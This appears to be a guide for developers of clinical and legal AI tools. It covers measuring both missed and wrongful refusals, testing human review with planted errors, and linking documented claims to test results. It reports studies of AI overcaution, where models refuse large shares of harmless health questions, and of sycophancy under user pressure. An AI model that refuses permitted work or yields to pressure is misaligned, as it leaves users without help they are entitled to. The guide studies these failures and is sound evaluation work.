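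A flat refusal can also fail the user. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. Giving one deadline for every jurisdiction fails, but so does replying "I cannot give legal advice about housing law." A good answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum.

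A developer can test whether a product mixes up legal systems by using the approach in *CrossLex* (2026), which covers labour law and four other fields in China, California and Germany. Its wrong answers include rules from another jurisdiction. A test of the case-law assistant could likewise include England's six-year limit on contract claims as a wrong answer to a question about Scots law.

Partial answers are harder to grade than refusals. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) examines models that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients, and it counts any failure to recognise a partly supported recommendation as over-refusal. But a model can fail either by calling the recommendation unsupported, which is too cautious, or by calling it fully supported, which drops the caveats. A developer should count these opposite mistakes separately.

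### The two refusal errors

A missed refusal is when the product answers a question it should decline, and a wrongful refusal is when it declines a question it should answer. Before counting either, graders need a rule for responses that do both. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) has a sensible rule, which counts a response as an answer if it calls the available information insufficient but still gives a substantive answer. Without this rule, a product could say it lacks enough information, give a dose for a child anyway, and get credit for declining.

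Suppose the medication assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% are out of scope. It declines 95% of those and wrongly declines 3% of the rest.

| | Declined | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| In scope | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

The product answers 10 requests that it should decline, and 294 of its 484 refusals, or 61%, are mistaken. If the developer published only that the product declines 95% of the requests it should, a hospital would not expect so many mistaken refusals. If the developer published only that the product declines 3% of the requests it should answer, the hospital would not learn about the 10 unsafe answers. Overall accuracy would be a worse measure than either, because this product handles 97% of requests correctly and one that never declined anything would score 98%.

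Mistaken refusals can cause harm. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Health-ORSC-Bench* that people who are repeatedly refused help may turn to less reliable sources. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* argues that overly cautious health answers can hurt users directly, especially those with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The documents should also give the share of out-of-scope requests the developer expects. If that share rose to 20%, perhaps because night staff also cover the children's ward, the same error rates would produce 100 missed refusals and 240 wrongful ones. Only 11% of refusals would then be wrongful, but there would be ten times as many unsafe answers.

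A stricter setting usually prevents some unsafe answers but causes more wrongful refusals. For example, if it raised correct refusals from 95% to 99% and wrongful refusals from 3% to 6%, it would prevent 8 unsafe answers and add 294 wrongful refusals, or about 37 for each unsafe answer prevented. Many hospitals would accept that ratio for children's doses, but few law firms would accept it for routine case searches.

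*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured how often models pick an answer when none is correct, and how often they reject every option when one is correct. Models had to identify the holding (a ruling on a point of law) for which a court had cited a case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". On those questions, six general language models still picked a holding between 38% and 86% of the time. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But it also chose "none" for 26% of the questions that had a correct holding, compared with under 8% for each general model.

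Demir weighs the errors by counting each wrong citation as k needless reviews. Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research, and so tries values of 1, 5 and 10. A developer has to make the same judgement when it chooses a setting, and should record the value it used.

Findings differ on how closely the two errors are linked. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless prompts. But Nakao and Takemoto found no significant correlation across the 72 models in their hospital-robot experiment. A developer therefore can't infer one error rate from the other and has to test both.

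### Refusal in the model and refusal in software

A refusal can come from the base model's training, from the product's standing instructions (which the model might not follow), or from ordinary software that blocks a request before it reaches the model.

Trained refusals vary widely between models. Zhang and colleagues gave 30 models about 1,000 hard but harmless health questions. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of them, the medical model MedGemma 4B refused 47.6%, and Qwen3-Next refused 0.2%. Refusals also varied by topic, with Claude Opus 4.1 refusing 83.5% of the questions related to biological and chemical harm but 36.6% of those related to self-harm. These rates are much higher than a hospital would see in ordinary use because the researchers chose questions that at least ten of the models refused. They still show how much a product's refusals could change with its base model.

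A model may also fail to refuse when it should. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers from models given altered medical evidence, even when the questions were potentially hazardous.

*Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) is a diagnostic aid for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs on a laptop without an internet connection. Its small model would ordinarily answer a question such as the gentamicin dose for a 3 kg newborn, so a separate program screens the clinician's text before the model receives it. The program declines five kinds of request: children's and weight-based doses, doses of controlled drugs or sedatives, other drug doses, prescriptions, and lethal doses.

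The screen rejects a message only if its wording signals both a request and a hazardous subject. If it checked only for a hazardous subject, it would also reject a note that a patient had already received 500 mg of an antibiotic.

The screen made no errors on 21 test questions kept out of development, declining 9 and passing 12, but this sample is too small to show that its error rates are low. At one-sided 95% confidence, the true rate of missed refusals could be as high as 28%, and the rate of wrongful refusals as high as 22%. At those rates, the 10,000 requests in the earlier example would lead to about 57 unsafe answers and more than 2,100 wrongful refusals. To show that the rates are below 5% and 3%, respectively, a developer would need to test at least 59 out-of-scope questions and 99 in-scope ones, with no errors on either.

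Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a refusal written in code gives the same result every time, can be tested and audited by others, and keeps working when the model changes. These are advantages, but the rule can still be wrong. If the medication assistant's screen looked for the word "child" and for ages under 18, it would miss "a Year 10 pupil" every time. A language model would probably recognise that the phrase refers to a child, though it might not decline on every run.

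Software works best when the trigger is a fact it can read reliably. The medication assistant could take the patient's date of birth from the hospital record and block every dose for a patient under 18. For triggers that depend on meaning, such as a suspected poisoning, the developer will probably need a model as well. Software also cannot undo the base model's refusals, so the developer has to test the whole product for wrongful refusals.

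### Asking the model to check its evidence

Prompting can change how a model handles missing information, but the effect is hard to measure. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested an instruction that told models to list the evidence they had and lacked, judge whether they had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if they did not. The July 2026 study compared this instruction with an ordinary prompt on 300 medical questions for each of four models.

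The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, meaning giving a definite recommendation based on insufficient or contradictory information, without clearly stating uncertainty or asking for what was missing. It fell from 49.3% of answers to 24.7% when GPT-5.4-nano graded them. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, it fell by 13.1 percentage points, about half as much.

Physicians reviewed some of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. Two physicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe and Sonnet had rated safe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano is useful for finding answers that a person should check, but its ratings are a poor basis for an error rate in a model card.

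The change in format probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. When Afrasyab kept the same headings but told the models to commit to an answer, unsafe overconfidence rose to 79.8%. The evidence-checking instruction also made the models ask for missing information more often, in 63.8% of answers compared with 10.6%.

In cases that already contained enough information, correct diagnoses across all four models fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and the share of cases in which the models declined or deferred rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

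| Model | Fall in unsafe overconfidence (GPT-5.4-nano as grader) | Fall in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 points | 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 points | 7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 points | 58 points |

The same wording barely reduced GPT-5.5's diagnostic performance but severely reduced that of Gemini 3.5 Flash. A single language model scored the diagnoses and no physician checked its scores, so Afrasyab calls the size of these losses provisional. Even if the estimates are only roughly right, a developer who copies a safety prompt from another product needs to measure wrongful refusals again on its own model.

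### A second model as a guard

A product can also check an answer after the base model has written it. LingSante MedGuard, for example, labels medical answers safe or unsafe. Its largest version, released in November 2026, had an average F1 score of 87.4 out of 100 across the 11 parts of its developers' own benchmark, the highest of any model they tested. F1 penalises both missed risks and false alarms.

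Despite that average, the guard has a serious weakness for a product like the medication assistant. It scored only 59.1 on drug interactions and 63.1 on contraindications, according to the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*. Half the answers in each test were unsafe, so random guessing would score about 50. Claude Fable 5, a general model, scored 57.2 and 66.7, which suggests that current models find these tasks hard.

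The report also shows that a model with a high detection rate can still raise many false alarms. One of the specialist models that the team built to train the guard had to recognise medical calculations with missing or conflicting information. It caught 94% of them, but its published scores imply that it also rejected about 30% of the answerable calculations. The test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable calculations. If only 2% were unanswerable, as with the out-of-scope requests above, about 94% of the model's alarms would be false.

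The guard's developers say that it reviews answers within a specified risk scope, does not diagnose or prescribe, and does not replace clinical judgement. They claim their results only for the tasks and settings they tested, and call for the guard to be validated in each setting and for cases outside the supported scope to be escalated to a human. The product developer must still decide whether an "unsafe" label leads to a refusal, a revised answer or a referral, and must count any good answers the guard blocks as wrongful refusals.

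### Long conversations and pressure from users

A refusal that works on the first question may fail later in the conversation. A pharmacist might mention a 15-year-old patient, ask several general questions and then ask for "the usual dose". A screen that reads only the latest message would let this request through, and the base model may no longer take the age into account. The developer should place the same out-of-scope requests early and late in test conversations and report the results separately.

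Users also object to refusals, sometimes with good reason. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues) treats sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, as a key safety dimension for medical models. *Thomson* tests something similar in law, using 401 scenarios that involve overruled cases. It presents them first as requests for advice and then as direct orders to draft an argument, which put more pressure on the model. The model passes the drafting test if it declines or writes a passage explaining why the lawyer cannot use the case.

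A developer can compare test results with and without long conversations and insistent users to see how much the model's refusals weaken under such pressure. The refusal statement should mention whether the tests included these conditions, but it need not include details that would help someone get around the boundary.

### A template for the refusal statement

A refusal statement needs a trigger, a behaviour, a test and both error rates. All results below are invented, and the upper limits are one-sided at 95% confidence.

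| Part | Medication assistant | Case-law assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The record or the conversation shows that the patient is under 18 | The question concerns law outside England and Wales, or could do so |
| Behaviour | Gives no dose and shows the paediatric pharmacy team's number | Asks for the jurisdiction if it is unclear; otherwise states that the collection covers England and Wales only and gives no conclusion on other law |
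| Test | Version 1.0; 300 questions about children and 600 about adults, one-third of them late in a conversation | Version 1.0; 200 questions that met the trigger and 400 clearly about England and Wales |
| Missed refusals | 3 of 300 (1%; upper limit 2.6%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%; upper limit 7.7%) |
| Wrongful refusals | 12 of 600 (2%; upper limit 3.2%) | 8 of 400 (2%; upper limit 3.6%) |

The trigger for refusal or escalation should be something a user can recognise in advance. A pharmacist could not tell from the phrase "high-risk questions" when to expect a refusal. If the stated behaviour is to ask a question or make a referral, graders should check that the product did so, because a refusal alone would leave the user without the promised help.

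The hospital should supply an out-of-hours contact and check that it works before staff start using the product, because a referral to the paediatric pharmacy team is useless at 3 a.m. if nobody answers the phone.

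## Setting and testing the human-review boundary

Even a product that declines the right questions will answer some of the others wrongly. Developers usually rely on a professional's check, within the human-review boundary, to catch those errors. That check can also fail, so it needs its own test.

### What a review statement contains

"All output must be reviewed by a professional" is a common but weak requirement. The *AI Guide for Legal Professionals* (2026), from ILTA, a legal technology association, and Thomson Reuters, a publisher that sells AI tools, similarly says that lawyers should not send AI output to a court or client, or otherwise rely on it, "without independent verification". Such rules make someone responsible without specifying what they must do. A pharmacist could comply with a rule like this by reading an answer and finding it plausible.

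A usable statement specifies which outputs need review, who reviews them, what source the reviewer checks them against, what action the review must precede, and how much time the reviewer has. The table gives examples for the two invented products, with invented times.

| Part | Medication assistant | Case-law assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Every dose of a drug on the hospital's high-risk list | Every case summary and every list of relevant cases |
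| Reviewer | A qualified pharmacist, even if a trainee asked the question | A lawyer who practises employment law in England and Wales |
| Source | The full entry, opened in the formulary itself, and the patient's latest kidney results | The cited paragraphs, and a separate search of another database for missing or later cases |
| Before what action | Giving the dose to the ward | Using the summary in advice or in a tribunal document |
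| Time | 2 minutes per answer | 12 minutes per judgment and 20 minutes for the search |

The time matters because a hospital has to staff the check. A pharmacist with 90 such answers in a shift would need three hours to review them. If the hospital cannot spare that time, the check described in the statement will not happen.

The errors a reviewer can find depend on the source they check against. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's court rules and guidance on AI, separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the search. Both reviewers in the table therefore use sources outside the product.

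Developers can use release-test results to decide which outputs need human review. In the hypothetical test described earlier, serious errors were four times as common in answers about anticoagulants as in answers about other drugs, but anticoagulants accounted for 5% of questions in practice. At those rates, 10,000 answers would include 20 serious errors about anticoagulants and 95 about other drugs. A developer that limits review to answers about anticoagulants has to justify leaving the 95 errors about other drugs unchecked.

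### Errors that pass review

Improving the model reduces errors but may also make reviewers less alert. The catch rates in this table are assumptions.

| | Earlier model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious errors | 100 (1%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| Assumed catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 9 |
| Errors that pass | 40 | 21 |

The improved model makes 70% fewer serious errors, but the number that pass review falls by just under half because reviewers are less alert. If they had stayed as alert as before, only 12 errors would have passed. The improved model is still safer, since even with no review its 30 errors would be fewer than the 40 that passed before.

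Review also becomes less productive as the model improves. At one minute per answer, checking 10,000 answers takes about 167 hours. Reviewers catch one error per 2.8 hours of work with the earlier model and one per 18.5 hours with the improved model. A hospital might then do better to concentrate on answers about the most dangerous drugs and check those properly.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

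Ordinary use produces too few model errors to measure how well people catch them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers counted 12 readings in which a pathologist came close to causing harm by adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those in which the prediction was wrong.

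The alternative is to plant known errors. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 US pharmacists each do 200 mock checks. The pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled prescription with a reference image and accepted or rejected it. An image-recognition model advised them on half the checks. The model was about 98% accurate, but the researchers selected cases so that its advice was right only 79% of the time. Half the pharmacists saw only the advice, and the others also saw a chart of the model's uncertainty.

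| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Across all checks, plain advice raised the share of correct decisions from 91.3% to 94.2%. This average hides the result in the second row, which covers prescriptions that would have given patients the wrong drug. That row rests on very little data, because each pharmacist saw only two such prescriptions with AI advice, so 76.7% and 83.3% correspond to 23 and 25 errors caught out of 30.

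For the medication assistant, the developer could give 30 pharmacists 100 answers each, 10 of them with a serious error. The errors should come from failures in the release tests, because invented errors may be easier to spot, and they should include missing warnings. The pharmacists should know that answers can be wrong, but not how many are. They should use the real screen, with the usual interruptions and the time allowed in the review statement. The developer would then record the errors caught, the good answers rejected and the minutes spent.

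Suppose the pharmacists catch 180 of the 300 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 65%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each pharmacist contributes ten results. A cautious developer would assume that pharmacists catch 54% of errors and miss the other 46%.

Even that may be optimistic, since pharmacists would meet far fewer errors at work than one in ten, and the higher rate could keep them alert. Planting 300 errors at a realistic rate of 1% would take 30,000 answers. A compromise is to give some pharmacists a longer session with fewer errors and see whether their catch rate drops.

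A second group should answer the same questions from the formulary alone. The assistant's 40 uncaught errors would be a small improvement if this group made serious errors in 0.5% of answers, or 50 in 10,000, but twice as many if the group's rate were 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000. The group's time matters too, because review can use up the time a tool was meant to save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that AI drafts of replies to patients could in some cases add editing work.

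### Overreliance among clinicians

Training people to be critical of AI does not reliably protect them from its errors. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

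Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

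The trial had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and its errors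 were frequent, so these figures should not be applied directly to hospital work.

Editing a draft produces similar failures. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. They sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, epocrates reports.

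The errors that reviewers miss also differ from those they catch. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts that clinicians chose to use, compared with 0.69 across all drafts. But subtle errors of reasoning, such as a missed need to escalate, made up a larger share of the errors in the used drafts. A test that planted only obvious mistakes would therefore overstate how much protection human review provides.

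Review can still remove many errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who has just seen the patient can recognise a misheard word much more easily than they can judge an unfamiliar recommendation. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a live trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits, the researchers could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's reports from notes by those who did not. They take this as evidence that physicians did not copy the reports wholesale, but the comparison does not measure how often physicians would have rejected a wrong report.

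### Lawyers and law students

The evidence on legal work is more limited. Williams finds that existing studies measure how often legal tools fail, but not how severe the failures are or how likely users are to catch them.

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, the best available trial, compared legal work done with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, with work done using OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Each of 127 law students completed two tasks under each condition (Michigan Law, 2025). Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). Invented material was about as common with Vincent AI as with no AI, but more common with o1-preview (AI World, 2026). The trial compared finished work and did not test the students on planted errors, so it does not measure how often they catch errors.

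A reviewer's burden depends on how often the tool invents sources. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. About 25% of citations were false for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. All of these models are now old. If errors were independent, a 6.57% rate would give a document with 20 citations about a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation.

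Wrong descriptions of real cases are harder to catch than invented cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the case did not support it. A lawyer who confirmed only that the case existed would have missed the error.

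Some people start checking only after a bad experience. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of Indian law students, those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. These are self-reports from a single survey, and careful checkers may simply have found more false citations. Most respondents knew that filing an invented case could put them in contempt of court, which suggests that fear of a penalty is not enough to make people check.

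### Designs that might help reviewers

Links to the exact passage are the most common aid, and the medication assistant relies on them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a similar design with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the product's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

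| Situation when physician and product disagreed | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, product right: physician changed to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, product wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians did not reliably notice when a source covered the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the last row contains only 48 decisions and the researchers did not assign source quality at random. The result is still a serious warning for developers who count a displayed source as proof of effective review.

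Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that links each statement in a summary to lines of witness testimony and lists facts the summary left out. The list is valuable, but a language model compiles it and may miss some omissions. They report no test with users. They cite earlier work in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced editing time, but neither result shows that the experts caught more errors.

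There is better evidence for displaying uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without warnings. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The warnings showed ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a color-coded accuracy rating (red, yellow or green) based on the average judgement of three other models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which part of the warnings helped.

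The rating came from other models, and developers should be wary of replacing it with the product's own confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested chatbots on Indian contract law and found that Meta AI gave confidently wrong answers 31.7% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 9.1 out of 10.

Written explanations have mixed effects. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time if it came as a list of five possible diagnoses, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare answer. The reasoning made radiologists no better at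 rejecting wrong advice than a bare answer did.

A forced check makes the reviewer do something before the product releases an answer. The physicians in Chanda's study in effect went through one, since they had to commit to an answer and rate every source before revising. They still gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. The researchers suggest testing an explicit check before any revision. A more demanding check for the medication assistant would make the pharmacist type in the patient's latest kidney result, which requires opening the record. Its effect on the catch rate would need measuring too.

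The way reviewers make corrections can also affect accuracy. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing its drafts directly, but it introduced errors, so a corrected answer may need a second check.

A second reader helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. If two pharmacists each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 16 of 100 errors get past both. If both miss the same errors because the answers are convincing, 40 still get through. The developer can measure this overlap by giving both readers the same planted errors.

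An automated second reader is cheaper than a human one. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal documents and had GPT-5 check the citations with search tools. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, including 83.2% of misdescribed cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its F1 score of 55.0% suggests that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. That share would be higher in ordinary documents, which contain fewer errors than the test set, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong.

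### Whether review justifies release

Many developers would release a product on modest evidence if a professional checks its output, and they can point to benefits. In Chanda's study, physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for every right one they abandoned, and law students produced better work with AI. Professionals are already responsible for work they delegate to junior colleagues, whose error rates nobody publishes. Waiting for large trials would also deny patients and clients the benefits of tools that keep improving.

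Williams, who works in the New York court system, objects that this passes the evaluation to the people least able to do it. Court rules require users to understand a tool's limits, but the evidence they would need does not exist. The state's bar association acknowledges that independent benchmarks are unavailable but still tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability. The courts' technology division approves tools as technologically safe, which does not mean that they suit a particular legal task. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that if false output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, liability should not depend only on whether the user noticed it.

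Human review is a reasonable safeguard against invented cases if the lawyer has time and access to a database. It is a poor safeguard against a missing judgment or a convincing but misapplied source, because the product's output gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. For those errors, the developer needs either a low error rate before review or a measurement of how often reviewers catch them.

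### When no professional is present

Patients and people without a lawyer often have nobody to check an answer. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that products aimed at patients may need stronger controls. The Oxford experiment with members of the public supports that view.

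People who represent themselves in court face the same difficulty, with more formal consequences. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. New York's model rule still applies to them.

Unless a developer has tested how well such users catch errors, it should not count them as reviewers and should assume they catch no errors. In the earlier example, a product with a 1% error rate and a professional reviewer let 40 serious errors through in 10,000 answers. An unreviewed product would need an error rate of 0.4% to match that. Telling users to consult a doctor does not change the calculation unless they do so before acting on the answer.

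It may still be fair to compare an AI legal tool with no help at all. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and notes that AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing readable. A developer serving these users could limit the product to tasks whose results users can check, such as finding the right court form on an official website, and send questions about deadlines or the strength of a case to a legal aid clinic that has agreed to take them.

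## Linking each statement to a test result

After writing its statements and running its tests, a developer still has to connect the two. Otherwise, a pharmacist who reads "not for patients with kidney disease" cannot tell whether the product failed a test on those patients or the developer was only being cautious. The usual templates do little to help. In the November 2024 draft of its model card, CHAI put known risks and limitations under "Warnings" and test results under "Key Metrics", with no field linking a warning to a result.

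A developer can make the connection with a table that has one row for each statement in the product's documents.

### Building the table

This is how the first row for the medication assistant might look, turned on its side. The product and all its results are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | "Answers dose and interaction questions about adult inpatients." |
| Hazard | A patient receives a wrong dose or a harmful combination of drugs |
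| Test set | Set A, written by pharmacists from outside the company |
| Number of cases | 600 |
| Acceptance criterion | Upper 95% limit for serious errors below 2% |
| Result | 9 errors, or 1.5% (0.8% to 2.8%): failed |
| Version | 1.0, candidate 1, with the formulary of 1 September 2026 |
| Accepted by | Nobody |

Before the test starts, the developer fills in everything except the result and the acceptance. The statement should use the exact words of the published document, because a paraphrase can be easier to support than the original. The entry for the test set can also include where the questions came from. CHAI's draft distinguishes between tests on the population that supplied the training data, on a different population, and on one institution's own data. A hospital can use that information to judge how far a result applies to its own patients.

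The last entry needs to name a person with the authority to refuse approval, not just "the safety team", so that a buyer knows whom to question. For example, the clinical safety officer must review and approve every version of the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a public record of risks in a UK health data standard.

If no row links a statement to a test result, the developer removes the statement or marks it "not tested". Suppose the developer claims in the brochure that the assistant "understands pasted clinical notes", but the release tests used only typed questions. The developer can delete the claim, write "Not tested with pasted clinical notes", or run the test. Similarly, Free Law Project does not consider a system ready to deploy unless it can evaluate, explain and monitor that system.

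Some statements need evidence other than a test. Someone can check the end date of the case-law assistant's collection by inspecting the collection. A decision to exclude emergencies needs a reason and the name of whoever made it. These statements still get rows, because a reader may want to check them too.

When a row fails, the developer must change the statement, repair the product and retest it with new questions, or stop the release. Adding "accuracy may vary" does not count as changing the statement. The failed row stays in the table so readers can see how many attempts came before a pass. A product with a true error rate of exactly 2% would pass a 900-question version of this test about 1.5% of the time. If its developer tried ten fresh sets of questions and reported only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to about 14%.

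### From a failed row to a release decision

The medication assistant's first row failed because the upper limit of 2.8% is above the 2% ceiling. The developer examines the nine errors and finds that four are among the 60 questions about patients with kidney impairment. The error rate for that group is 6.7%, with an interval from 2.6% to 15.9%, so even the lower limit is above the ceiling. A real weakness is plausible, since the assistant had already failed a separate test on dialysis patients.

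The product would still narrowly miss the ceiling if the developer removed the kidney questions. It would have 5 errors in 540 questions, or 0.9%, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.1%.

The result without the worst group should not count as a pass even if its upper limit were 1.9%, because the developer chose which group to remove after seeing the results. Removing the worst group lowers the error rate even when the errors fell by chance. If nine errors were scattered at random over ten groups of 60 questions, the chance that at least one group had four or more would be about 8%. A developer that can also regroup the questions by age, ward or type of drug has many more chances to find a group with many errors and remove it.

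The kidney result is therefore a good reason to run another test, but it cannot turn the earlier failure into a pass. Before that test, the developer changes the assistant so that it reads the patient's kidney results from the hospital record and gives no dose if they show impairment or if there is no result from the past 48 hours. This version is candidate 2, and the results for candidate 1 do not apply to it.

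Pharmacists from outside the company then write 900 new questions about adults without kidney impairment. The assistant can make up to nine serious errors on these 900 questions and still pass. It makes eight, or 0.9% (interval 0.5% to 1.7%), and passes. The developer took a real risk of failing, since a product with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test only about 59% of the time.

The developer now lists kidney impairment as an unsupported scenario and documents the reason and the numbers. The new refusal needs its own test, because it helps only if the assistant recognises these patients. The developer writes 300 questions in which the assistant should give no dose. In 100 of them the pharmacist mentions the impairment, in another 100 it appears only in the record, and in the remaining 100 the latest kidney result is normal but too old. The assistant gives a dose in two of the 300.

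The developer finds that the assistant wrongly refuses 18 of the 900 questions it should answer. Those refusals could have made the error rate look too low, so the developer also calculates the rate for the 882 questions that the assistant answered. The upper limit for that rate is 1.8%, which still passes.

The table now has these rows, all for version 1.0. P. Novak is the developer's clinical safety officer (also invented).

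| Statement | Hazard | Test set | Criterion | Result and 95% interval | Candidate | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answers dose and interaction questions about adult inpatients without kidney impairment." | Wrong dose or missed interaction | Set B, 900 questions | Serious errors: upper limit below 2% | 8 (0.9%; 0.5% to 1.7%) | 2 | P. Novak |
| "Not supported for patients with kidney impairment. In testing, 4 of 60 answers contained a serious error." | Missing dose reduction | Set A, 60 of 600 questions | None set in advance for this group | 4 (6.7%; 2.6% to 15.9%) | 1 | Nobody |
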